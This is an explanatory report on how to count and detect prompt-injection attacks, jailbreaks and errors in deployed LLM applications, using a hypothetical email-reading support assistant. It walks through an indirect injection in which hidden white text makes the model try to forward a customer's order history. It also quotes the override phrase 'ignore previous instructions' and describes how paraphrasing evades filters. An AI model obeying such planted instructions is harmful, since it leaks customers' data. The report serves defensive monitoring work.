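# Measuring the frequency and severity of attacks and errors against LLM applications in production

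## Attacks, errors and the units in which they are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, having learned from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow which. An LLM application combines such a model with instructions, data sources and often tools the model can call, such as a search engine, a customer database or an email account. Once an application is in production, with real customers using it, its team wants to know how often people attack it, how often it fails without being attacked, and how much harm results. The answers depend heavily on what the team counts as an attack or an error, and on what it divides the count by.

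Take an invented case: a company runs a customer-support assistant that can read and send email, and the assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month.

### Attacks

Each time the assistant answers, the application combines the developer's instructions, the customer's message and whatever the assistant has fetched into one long text, called the prompt. Prompt injection is text inside the prompt that makes the model follow an attacker's aims. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how models process text. A database engine handles instructions and stored data differently, so a developer can enforce the boundary between them. A model has no such boundary because it predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. David C thinks it quite possible that no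 one will ever fully fix this weakness, so teams need to keep monitoring how often prompt injection occurs.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes this as the original scenario, in which somebody with access to the model tries to override the application's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the model and plants text in a document, email or web page that the application will read later. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) named this attack. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. When the planted text arrives by email, the customer in the conversation may well be the victim, so a tally of "users who attacked us" could count the victim as an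 attacker.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "jailbreak" to mean an input that obtains a response the model would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak targets the model's own safeguards, whereas a prompt injection may be a request for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding a message, that the application's owner never wanted. However, the security vendor Trend Micro treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, its summary of the 2025 ranking of the main risks to LLM applications by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Two teams with identical traffic could therefore publish different counts of "prompt injections" without either making a mistake.

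### Errors, and the trouble with intent

An error is a wrong or unwanted output or action with no attacker involved. The support assistant might invent a refund period (a fabricated fact), cancel the wrong order (a wrong action), give legal advice that the company forbids (a policy breach) or show one customer another's address (a data leak).

Several entries in the latest OWASP (2026) ranking, published in August, cover errors as well as attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, "misinformation" is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output credible enough to influence a person or an automated process, and "sensitive information disclosure" is the exposure of confidential data through an unauthorised channel. "Excessive agency" covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated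 model outputs. This last definition deliberately includes both attacks and misunderstandings, because either can cause the same damage, such as a deleted file.

If the assistant emails a customer's order history to a stranger, it may have followed an instruction hidden in an incoming email, or it may have confused two customers with the same surname. The outgoing message is the same in both cases, so a team that kept only outputs cannot tell the attack from the error.

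Keeping the inputs helps, but it doesn't establish intent. A customer who types "ignore what I said before" may be probing the assistant or correcting an order number. A forwarded email containing "send this to everyone on the account" may come from a thief or from an office manager who has never heard of language models. OWASP's definition of prompt injection, as worded by Infosecurity Magazine, covers input from either a legitimate user or a malicious actor if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A count based on that definition will be higher than a count of attacks by people who meant harm. For the support assistant, it is probably safer to count harmful outputs first, meaning outputs that break the application's safety rules whatever the cause, and to record the cause separately, with "undetermined" as a permitted answer.

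### From exposure to harm

An attack that causes harm goes through four stages. Exposure occurs when the application processes text that an attacker could have written. An attempt occurs when that text contains an input intended to make the application misbehave. The attempt succeeds if the application then does what the attacker wanted, and the success causes harm if somebody loses money, privacy or something else of value. Only some cases at each stage reach the next, so each stage has its own rate.

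Suppose that 1,000 of the support assistant's 1,000,000 conversations contain one attempt each, that 50 of these attempts succeed and that 5 do harm.

| Stage | Conversations | Share of all conversations | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled in the month | 1,000,000 | 100% | – |
| Contain an attempt | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Attempt succeeds | 50 | 0.005% | 5% |
| Success does harm | 5 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |

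Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed in a month, each compromising a different conversation out of a million. Then 5% of attacks succeed and one conversation in 20,000 is compromised. The share of attacks that succeed measures how well the application resists the attackers it happens to have, while the share of conversations compromised is closer to what a customer or an insurer would care about. The two can move separately. If members of a web forum send another 9,000 clumsy attempts for fun and all of them fail, the success rate per attempt falls from 5% to 0.5%, while the number of compromised conversations stays at 50. A chart of success per attempt would show a tenfold improvement even though the application's defences had not changed.

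Exposure is the easiest stage for teams to leave out. Every conversation is exposed to direct injection because a user types into it, but only some are exposed to indirect injection. Suppose the assistant opens one outside email in each of 200,000 of the month's one million conversations, and 400 of the 1,000 attempts arrive that way. The indirect rate is then 0.04% of all conversations but 0.2% of exposed ones. If the company later lets the assistant open an email in every conversation and attackers carry on as before, the 0.2% rate predicts 2,000 such attempts a month, while the 0.04% rate still predicts 400.

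Failed attempts are also worth recording. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and advises teams to watch for failed tool calls as a sign of an attack's early stages.

Errors have a shorter chain, from opportunity to error to harm, and what counts as an opportunity depends on the kind of error. Wrong actions are best measured as a share of actions taken, and fabricated facts as a share of answers that state facts.

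### Choosing a unit

Every rate in the table above is per conversation. Counting the same events in other units gives different rates. If conversations average ten messages and the 1,000 attempts take up 2,000 messages, one message in 5,000 contains part of an attempt, compared with one conversation in 1,000. If the 600 attempts that users typed came from only 40 of 400,000 accounts, one user in 10,000 made an attempt. Of the 200,000 emails the assistant opened, 400 contained planted text, which is one document in 500. Any of these could be published as the attack rate, though the highest is twenty times the lowest.

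An agent is an application in which the model takes a series of steps by calling tools, and the natural unit for measuring it is often the single action. If the assistant makes 2,000,000 tool calls in the month and the 50 successful attacks lead to 80 unwanted calls, one call in 25,000 served an attacker. That rate is somewhat useful to an engineer deciding which tool to restrict, but it would badly mislead a customer, who experiences whole conversations rather than individual tool calls.

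Longer units are also more likely to contain at least one event. If 1% of the assistant's replies contain an error and errors are independent, about 5% of five-reply conversations contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, because a misreading early in a conversation spoils later replies, so the same 1% error rate affects fewer than 5% of conversations. Attacks cluster too. The 400 bad emails may be one mass mailing with three variants of the text. The team would then count three attacks to measure how inventive its attackers are, or 400 to measure how many customers they reached.

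### Four measures of a detector

Reading a million conversations by hand is impractical, so teams rely on detectors (rules, trained classifiers or other language models) that flag a unit as an attack or an error. The number of flags only roughly approximates the number of events, and four fractions describe the relation between them.

| Measure | Definition | For attempts against the support assistant |
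|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | True events ÷ all units | 1,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Flagged events ÷ all true events | Share of the 1,000 that the detector flags |
| Specificity | Unflagged non-events ÷ all non-events | Share of the other 999,000 that it leaves unflagged |
| Precision | Flagged events ÷ all flags | Share of flagged conversations that really contain an attempt |

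Sensitivity and specificity describe how the detector treats each type of conversation. Precision also depends on prevalence, so a detector that performs very well on a test set that is half attacks can produce mostly false alarms on traffic where attacks are rare. Precision is the easiest of the four to measure because it requires checking only flagged conversations, while the others need true labels for at least some unflagged ones. However, precision gives no information about the attacks the detector missed.

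### Why a pre-release success rate is not a production rate

In red teaming, testers attack a system before its release and often publish an attack success rate. The name is slightly inaccurate, because the figure usually gives the share of attack *goals* that the testers met (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). A goal is one thing the tester wants, such as guidance on creating a phishing website. The tester may try many wordings, or ask the same question repeatedly, and commonly counts the goal as met if any response meets it.

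So persistence alone can raise the rate. If one try works with probability p and the tries are independent, then

P(success within K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each try has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01). Over 90 tries, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, although no single try is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison of two jailbreaks on one model, where the newer method scored 89% and the older 31%. The older method was scored on one response per goal and the newer on the best of 392, enough tries to turn even a 1% chance per try into 98%. They then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting, and met 83% of the goals. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%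 on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition probably accounts for much of what looked like skill.

The rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded can change the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the responses, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing they were. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The models are small, two of them are old, and the study had no independent human labels for measuring each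 evaluator's errors, so none of the three percentages is a good estimate of the attack's success rate against a current product. They still differ enough that a success rate reported without its scoring rule should be treated with caution.

Even with a perfect judge and a fixed number of tries, a pre-release attack success rate would not measure how often attacks succeed in production. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the rate as an estimate that depends on a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. The tester sets all three before release, but attackers in production choose their own goals and effort, and most users are not attacking anything. Testers may also include prompts that do not clearly call for a policy violation. Of ten "political activities" prompts in one benchmark, Chouldechova and colleagues judged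 that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly fine.

The support assistant illustrates how far success rates in testing and production can differ. If planted emails of a sophisticated type succeed 32% of the time and all other attacks succeed 2% of the time, a tester who tries equal numbers of each reports 17%. If the month's real traffic contains 100 attempts of the sophisticated type and 900 others, 50 succeed (32 + 18), or 5%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of attacks. To estimate production results from the test, the team needs the production mix and the share of conversations that contain an attack, which it can learn only from production. Even then, the estimate assumes that real attackers execute each type about as well as the testers did.

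### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest survey of the obstacles to measuring systems in use is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as AI 800-4. It combines a review of 87 papers with notes from three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendance figures in its appendix (33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people at the largest session) add up to 216.

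They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality;
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

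Attacks fall mainly under security, while errors fall under functionality, human factors and compliance. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A team that gives each category its own dashboard could easily count one leaked address twice, or assume that it was counted on another dashboard.

Many of the obstacles Rao and colleagues collected concern the count itself. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and the literature offered no standard metrics. Logs are scattered across distributed systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened in a single request. Correct labels for live traffic are late, expensive or never available, and without them a team can't work out the sensitivity of its detectors. User feedback is a poor substitute for these labels. One participant expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy people. Rao and colleagues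 also cite the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, who concede that it cannot definitively establish what a user meant by a request.

Comparing companies is even harder. Incident databases each apply their own criteria, the term "AI incident" has no clear definition, and one participant complained that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage. All this is testimony, which Rao and colleagues recorded in near-verbatim notes, and they did not estimate how many teams face each problem. The literature review also stopped at June 2025. The evidence is persuasive as a list of things that can go wrong with a count, partly because the workshops and the papers often agree.

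For its 2026 ranking, OWASP gathered 7,714 incident records from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used classifiers to find 6,639 with enough detail to sort, according to the software-security company ReversingLabs. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts, while misinformation ranked among the most frequent. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases and the count understates the risk. That may well be right, but practitioners may also overrate the danger, or many successful injections may be recorded as ordinary errors because nobody could trace the cause. Incident records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they leave out failed attempts and conversations in which nothing happened.

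## Recording what the application did

A reviewer who reads one of the support assistant's conversations weeks later has only what the team recorded at the time. The reviewer must work out from that record whether anyone attempted an attack, whether it succeeded and what the application did as a result. The customer's message and the final reply are often not enough, because an indirect injection may appear in neither.

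### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer types "Has the courier replied about my parcel?" The application sends the model this question and the developer's instructions, known as system instructions. The model requests a call to the email-reading tool, and the application runs it. The tool returns a message that appears to come from the courier. The sender has added a line under the delivery details, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the customer's order history to an outside address.

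The application adds the email to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model generates a call to the email-sending tool, with the outside address as the recipient and the order history attached. A guardrail (a detector in the request path that can block or change an input or output) blocks the call. The application calls the model a third time. The model writes that the parcel will arrive on Thursday, and the customer never learns of the attack.

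A trace is the linked record of every step the application took to answer one request. Here it would need the following contents.

| Step | What to record | What a reviewer can decide from it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Exact text, time, account and conversation identifiers | Whether the customer typed any part of the attack |
| System instructions | Exact text, or a version number that leads to it | Whether the developer had allowed the action |
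| Retrieved email | Full text as the model received it, sender, message identifier | Whether there was an attempt, and where it came from |
| Model call | Exact model version, settings, everything the model returned | Whether the model followed the planted line |
| Tool call | Tool name, arguments, result, whether the tool ran | Whether the attempt succeeded, and what left the company |
| Guardrail verdict | Item checked, decision, reason, score, detector version | Whether the guardrail stopped the attempt |
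| Reply | The model's draft and the text the customer received | Whether a harmful output reached the customer |

The source of each piece of text is easy to lose. If the application pastes the question and the email into one block and records only that block, a reviewer can't tell whether the customer or the email's sender wrote the planted line.

Blocked outputs are just as easy to lose. The model followed the planted line, but the attempt failed because the guardrail stopped the application from sending the email. A team that records only delivered outputs would have a record of only a polite exchange about a parcel, and would count no attempt. It also wouldn't know how heavily it relies on the guardrail. If the guardrail blocks 150 such actions in a month and 50 get through, the model has followed the attacker's text 200 times. If an attacker then found a wording that the guardrail misses,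 many actions like those 150 could succeed.

The tool's name shows that the assistant tried to send an email, and the arguments show the recipient and attachments. If the guardrail had allowed the call, the result would show whether the mail server accepted the message. If the call had timed out, the reviewer would need the server's log, because the server may have sent the message before the connection failed.

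To compare results over time, the team needs a record of which versions of the model, the instructions and the detector were in use. If the number of recorded successful attacks doubles in a week, the cause could be a new wave of attacks or a side effect of an update. The model can change even when the team changes nothing, because a provider can point an existing model name at a newer model.

### A shared format for traces

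OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* is a walkthrough from an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, including a set of "semantic conventions" (agreed field names) for generative AI. The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation such as a model call, with named fields called attributes. Each span points to the span that started it, so the spans of one request form a tree. An event records something that happened at a single moment, and it can be attached to a span. For the parcel request, the tree might look like this:

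```
invoke_agent support-assistant
├── chat                      model requests read_email
├── execute_tool read_email   returns the courier's message
├── chat                      model requests send_email
├── execute_tool send_email
│   └── guardrail check       blocks the call
└── chat                      model writes the reply
```

With default settings, the team would have little more than this outline. OpenTelemetry records model names, durations and token counts (text length in word fragments) by default, but leaves out prompts, tool arguments and tool results because they can contain sensitive data. A reviewer would see that the assistant read an email and then tried to send one, but an ordinary request to forward a receipt would produce the same outline.

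OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes three ways for developers to handle content. By default, they record none. They can also record it on the spans, which suits testing environments and other cases where volume is manageable and privacy constraints are few. The third option is to store it separately and put a reference on the span, which the project recommends for production when volume or sensitivity is a concern. Separate storage lets a company show engineers the timings without showing them what customers wrote. The project plans to define a common way to write the references but has not yet done so.

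Once a team turns on content capture, the trace records each message in the prompt with its role. Text that a tool returned has the role "tool" and the identifier of the call that fetched it, so the trace shows how the courier's email reached the model. This works only if the application passes the email to the model as a tool result. The project's example has no field for who wrote the text, so the support team would have to add the sender itself.

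Applications that search a collection of documents produce a retrieval span, which under OpenTelemetry's conventions should record at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. These are weak evidence of an attack, because the identifier no longer leads to the text the model read if somebody later edits the web page or deletes the email. Storing a copy of the text solves this problem. With only a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text), an investigator can detect that the text has changed but can't recover the original.

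The registry of field names in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has separate fields for the model the application requested (e.g. `gpt-4`) and the model that responded (e.g. `gpt-4-0613`). It also has fields for the agent's version and the prompt's name, but not for the prompt's version. To track edits to the instructions, the support team would need to add its own field or give the agent a new version after each edit.

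### Recording verdicts

The trace should also include detectors' verdicts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define an event called `gen_ai.evaluation.result` for evaluations of a model's output. The event must include the evaluation's name and, where applicable, a numerical score and a label such as "pass" or "fail". The label matters because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" from one evaluator and "not relevant" from another. OpenTelemetry also recommends including a written explanation. The event attaches to the span of the operation or, if that isn't possible, carries the response's identifier, so a judge (a language model that applies a rubric) could add its verdict hours later. An evaluator that times out can record an error type instead of a score, and the team should count that output as unjudged rather than as a pass.

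*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that a program other than OpenTelemetry has to produce the verdict. The event is also awkward for recording attacks, because the evidence of an attempt is usually in an input, such as the courier's email. It has no field for the evaluator's version, so a team that upgrades its evaluator may mistake the effect of the upgrade for a change in the assistant.

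The old registry lists no operation name for a guardrail check, but Microsoft has added a guardrail span to its own OpenTelemetry library. The span sits under the operation it protects, such as a model or tool call, and records what the guardrail examined, its decision to allow or deny, and optionally a reason. Recording the content before and after the check is opt-in. Each risk the guardrail finds becomes a separate `microsoft.security.finding` event. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a risk category and a severity for each finding, while the score and the policy's identifier and version are optional. For measurement, it would be wise to treat the policy version as mandatory.

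These records make double counting easy. If three guardrails run in sequence and each reports two risks in the courier's email, the trace will contain six findings for one attempt. A blocked email can also leave an `execute_tool` span even though the tool never ran. The support team should group findings by conversation and check the guardrail's decision before counting a tool call as an action.

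A draft enhancement proposal for OpenTelemetry, on GitHub, would instead add five attributes under the name `agent.threat.detection`: the rule that fired, the ruleset it belongs to, the severity, the action taken and an identifier for correlating detections. This format only partly overlaps with Microsoft's event, so a company that combined logs in both formats would have to translate between them. Libraries also differ in when they write the record. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the default engine in its NeMo Guardrails library builds the spans from an internal log after the request completes. A request that crashes halfway may therefore leave no guardrail spans, so it is worth testing for this before relying on the counts.

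### The conventions are still in development

OpenTelemetry gives this format the status "Development" on its pages about model spans and events and in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. On the model-call span, only general fields are labeled "stable", namely the error type and the server's address and port. Two blog posts contradict this status and give different dates for the change. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026), a vendor's post, reports that the spans for model calls left experimental status early in 2026. amtocsoft's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a personal post, dates stability to late 2025.

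The conventions have since moved from those pages to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) dates the repository to 5 May 2026. Wang checked it on 21 August and found the conventions still in Development, with no official release.

Field names can change after a team has built dashboards that depend on them. Greptime (2026) describes how version 1.37 of the conventions replaced one event per message with three attributes that hold the system instructions, the inputs and the outputs. The project has also replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A query that uses an old name returns nothing, and a chart of attacks built on it falls to zero without an error message. Older instrumentation is supposed to keep its format until the team opts in to the new one, so two services in the same company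 may well emit different fields. It is safest to store the version of the conventions with each trace and to rerun known test attacks after every upgrade.

### What missing records do to the count

Storing every trace is expensive, so many teams keep a sample. If the support assistant's team keeps a random 1% of its 1,000,000 conversations, the sample will include about 10 of the month's 1,000 attempts. It has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing all 50 successes, and a 95% chance of missing all 5 conversations that did harm. A sample with no harmful conversations is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred.

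The team can instead wait until each conversation ends, keep every one a detector flagged, and add a random 1% of the rest. This preserves more attacks but distorts any rate calculated directly from the log. If detectors flag 5,000 of 1 million conversations, the log will contain those 5,000 and about 9,950 others, so a third of the logged conversations are flagged, compared with 0.5% of real traffic. To correct this, the team must count each unflagged conversation in the log as 100. It can do so only if it recorded the sampling rate at the time.

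Sampling should also keep conversations whole. The assistant may read a planted instruction while answering one request and act on it two requests later. If the application keeps each request's trace independently with 10% probability, it will keep both traces only 1% of the time. Sampling by conversation identifier solves this, but OpenTelemetry requires the identifier only when the instrumentation has one available. OpenTelemetry also recommends that any separate upload of content run regardless of the sampling decision, so a team could end up with the text of an email but no trace of what the assistant did with it.

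Truncation can lead a reviewer to mistake an attack for an error. Message text can exceed the size limits of the system that stores the traces, and OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation shorten individual messages. Suppose the limit is 4,000 characters and the planted line is at the bottom of a longer quoted email thread. The model received the line, but the reviewer sees only a harmless email followed by an unexplained leak, and will probably record an error. Long documents are a convenient place to hide instructions, so attacks may be more common in the lost text than in the text that was kept. Recording the original length at least lets the reviewer see that text is missing.

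Redaction can remove the evidence of an attack. A filter that replaces every email address with "[EMAIL]" makes the attacker's address look the same as the customer's. The application could instead give each address its own code and use the same code every time that address appears, so that a reviewer can see that the recipient was neither the customer nor the courier. It could also record whether the recipient appears on the customer's account before redacting the address, but the team has to think of such questions in advance.

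Logs may also be split between companies. Many applications send model calls through a gateway, which routes them to model providers. Wang, writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, concedes that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, and that local retrieval and tool use need their own instrumentation. In the parcel example, the gateway's log would contain the planted line and the model's request to send the email, while the mail provider's log would record whether the email was sent. Unless the two logs share an identifier, the team may count the same attack twice, once as an attempt with an unknown outcome and once as a leak with an unknown cause.

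Retention rules can delete the records a team needs to investigate an incident. If the company deletes message text after 30 days and a customer disputes a cancelled order on day 45, the team can count the complaint but probably can't establish whether an injection caused the cancellation. The team also can't run a better detector over the deleted conversations, so if the number of detected attacks rises after it introduces one, the rise could be due to the detector finding more of them. Keeping the labels and versions after deleting the text preserves the old totals, but nobody can check them any more.

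### Measuring without keeping the text

Protecting customers often means accepting these losses, and how much is lost depends on the method. The least intrusive approach is to run the detectors while the application still has the text in memory, keep the verdicts and discard the text. This doesn't change the number of flags, but nobody can later read the conversations the detectors missed, or search past traffic for a newly discovered type of attack. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of a small random sample for a few days, under restricted access, so that people can label it before deletion.

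Differential privacy adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can be confident whether a particular person's data contributed. In a common version, where each person can change a count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but more noise. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, which is 1.4% of the month's 1,000 attempts, but 28% of the 50 successes and almost three times the 5 harmful cases. Splitting the successes by attack type increases the relative error, because each smaller count needs noise of the same size. The noise therefore most distorts the counts of the rarest events, which are usually the ones a team most wants to be accurate.

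Asking customers for consent to share their conversations introduces bias instead of noise. Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations contain an attempted attack, and customers agree to share 20% of ordinary conversations but only 5% of those with an attempt. The shared set would contain 199,850 conversations, 50 of them with an attempt, so the measured rate would be 0.025%. A larger set would not help if the same people kept refusing. Tools that summarise conversations in groups, such as Anthropic's Clio, avoid showing analysts individual chats, but a summary can omit the one line that distinguishes an attack from an error.

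### Reports from outside the trace

Some failures look normal in the logs. The blogger amtocsoft describes a customer who complained of being charged $1,840 twice on one invoice. An agent had stalled, restarted from a saved state and called the payment tool again. The logs held both calls, but nothing linked the second to the original conversation, and the dashboards showed no problem. The story comes from a single blog post that is wrong about the conventions' status, but it is plausible because each charge would look valid on its own.

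User reports cover only what users can see. The customer with the parcel could not have reported an email they didn't know about, although a stranger who received someone else's order history might. People also complain about correct answers they dislike, such as a refused refund. Reports from a "report" button are therefore useful as cases to check, but their number is a poor measure of the error rate.

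Support tickets usually describe a symptom ("why did you cancel my order?") but not its cause. Records of refunds, reinstated orders and replacement shipments show errors that staff had to repair, even if the customer never blamed the assistant. They include a date and often an amount of money. Most refunds have nothing to do with the assistant, so staff need a reason code for its mistakes. Without one, somebody has to compare refunds with the assistant's recorded actions.

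Teams should record bug reports from engineers and outside security researchers separately from attacks, because a report describes a weakness that may have affected nobody or thousands of people. If a researcher shows that white text in an email can make the application forward a message, the team should log one weakness and then search its stored traces for other emails that used it. Counting the report as one of the month's attacks would give little indication of how many customers were affected.

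One leaked order history could produce a ticket, a refund and a detector's flag. If all three records include the conversation identifier, the team can count the leak once. The team can also compare tickets with flags to find harm the detectors missed. If people confirm 20 harmful outputs from tickets and the detectors had flagged 12 of them, the detectors missed at least 8. However, 12 out of 20, or 60%, is not a sound estimate of the detectors' sensitivity, because tickets over-represent harm that customers notice. Similarly, a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean the assistant has become worse. Reports might triple in July because the company added a report button in June.

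## Detecting attempted and successful attacks

A team with complete traces still has to find the attacks in them. A detector can find attempts by checking the text that enters the prompt, such as a customer's message or an email the assistant opens. Finding successful attacks takes a different kind of detector, because success is visible only in what the application did afterwards.

Most detectors of attempts fall into four types.

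| Detector | Input | Output | Cost per check | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A message or document | Match or no match | Almost nothing | Rewordings and encoded text |
| Trained classifier | A message or document, often cut to a fixed length | A score from 0 to 1 | One run of a small model | Text unlike its training data, or beyond the cut |
| LLM classifier | The text, a question about it and often the user's request | A verdict, or the probability of "yes" | A full model call, often about a second | Attacks that the question doesn't cover |
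| Cascade | The same text, in stages | The last stage's verdict | A cheap check on everything and a costly one on suspects | Anything the first stage lets through |

### Text patterns

The simplest detector searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data* (Sobolik, 2024), a post for the monitoring vendor Datadog, recommends searching request logs for strange links, hex-encoded messages and phrases from common jailbreaks.

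Keyword and pattern searches can miss nearly all injections. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), one such search flagged 3.5% of the injections and none of the ordinary prompts in a mixed set. In a second test, it flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts chosen because they discuss security or resemble instructions. On the support assistant, a filter like this would miss most attackers but might well flag a customer asking whether a suspicious email is a scam.

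Attackers can also evade pattern filters by rewording their prompts. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built a filter from eight patterns and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates. Paraphrasing reduced the share of attacks blocked by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract the system instructions. A fall in pattern matches may therefore mean only that attackers have changed their wording.

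### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score. The team chooses a threshold and flags everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore distinguishes a classifier's ability to score attacks higher than harmless text from its ability to make acceptable block-or-allow decisions when only a few false alarms are tolerable. A classifier that is good at the first can still be unusable because it is poor at the second.

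In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors on the text that an agent's tools return. Liu used two simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and Slack, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, which guaranteed that every output was harmless, and then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data.

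At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged from 0% to 93% of the harmless outputs. One, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated." Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Blocking those outputs would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a single false alarm stops a task.

The false-positive rate is the share of non-attacks that a detector flags, or 1 minus its specificity. Liu set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% and measured the share of attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo's main test. PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which had the same form as Liu's test inputs but didn't contain the attack strings Liu used. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text resembling tool outputs,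 caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench. Liu chose where in τ-bench to plant the attacks and used only published ones, so the 100% can't be used to predict the share Horizon-Labs would catch in a live service.

The format of the text also affects false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught almost as many attacks. So a routine change to how the support assistant formats its emails could cut the number of flags by more than half even if the attacks stayed the same.

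Detection rates also vary with subject matter. One of the classifiers that Shire and Kim trained caught 99.9% of injections phrased in medical vocabulary but 43.5% of those in programming vocabulary. Their best classifier scored above 0.98 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, yet flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

### What *When Benchmarks Lie* implies for vendors' figures

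A classifier can score well by learning where its test examples came from instead of what an attack looks like. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this might inflate results. It combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The 47% that were malicious included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails and tool results. The detectors were mostly linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the numbers an LLM computes internally while processing a text.

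Cross-validation, the usual evaluation, splits the pooled prompts at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains on every dataset except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The comparison used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

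With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the share of pairs in which a benign input scored higher than an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Accuracy on individual datasets was even less predictable. Leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1% in one case, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% in another. A probe on Llama detected 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset of poisoned tool results, while a probe on a small Qwen model detected none.

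Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A second classifier that Fomin trained on the same internal numbers identified the dataset correctly 89.1% of the time. Such shortcuts are a plausible explanation for the drop, but the evidence is incomplete. Deleting 14 features Fomin had identified as shortcuts lowered AUC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. Part of the drop may also come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, because their best thresholds varied widely.

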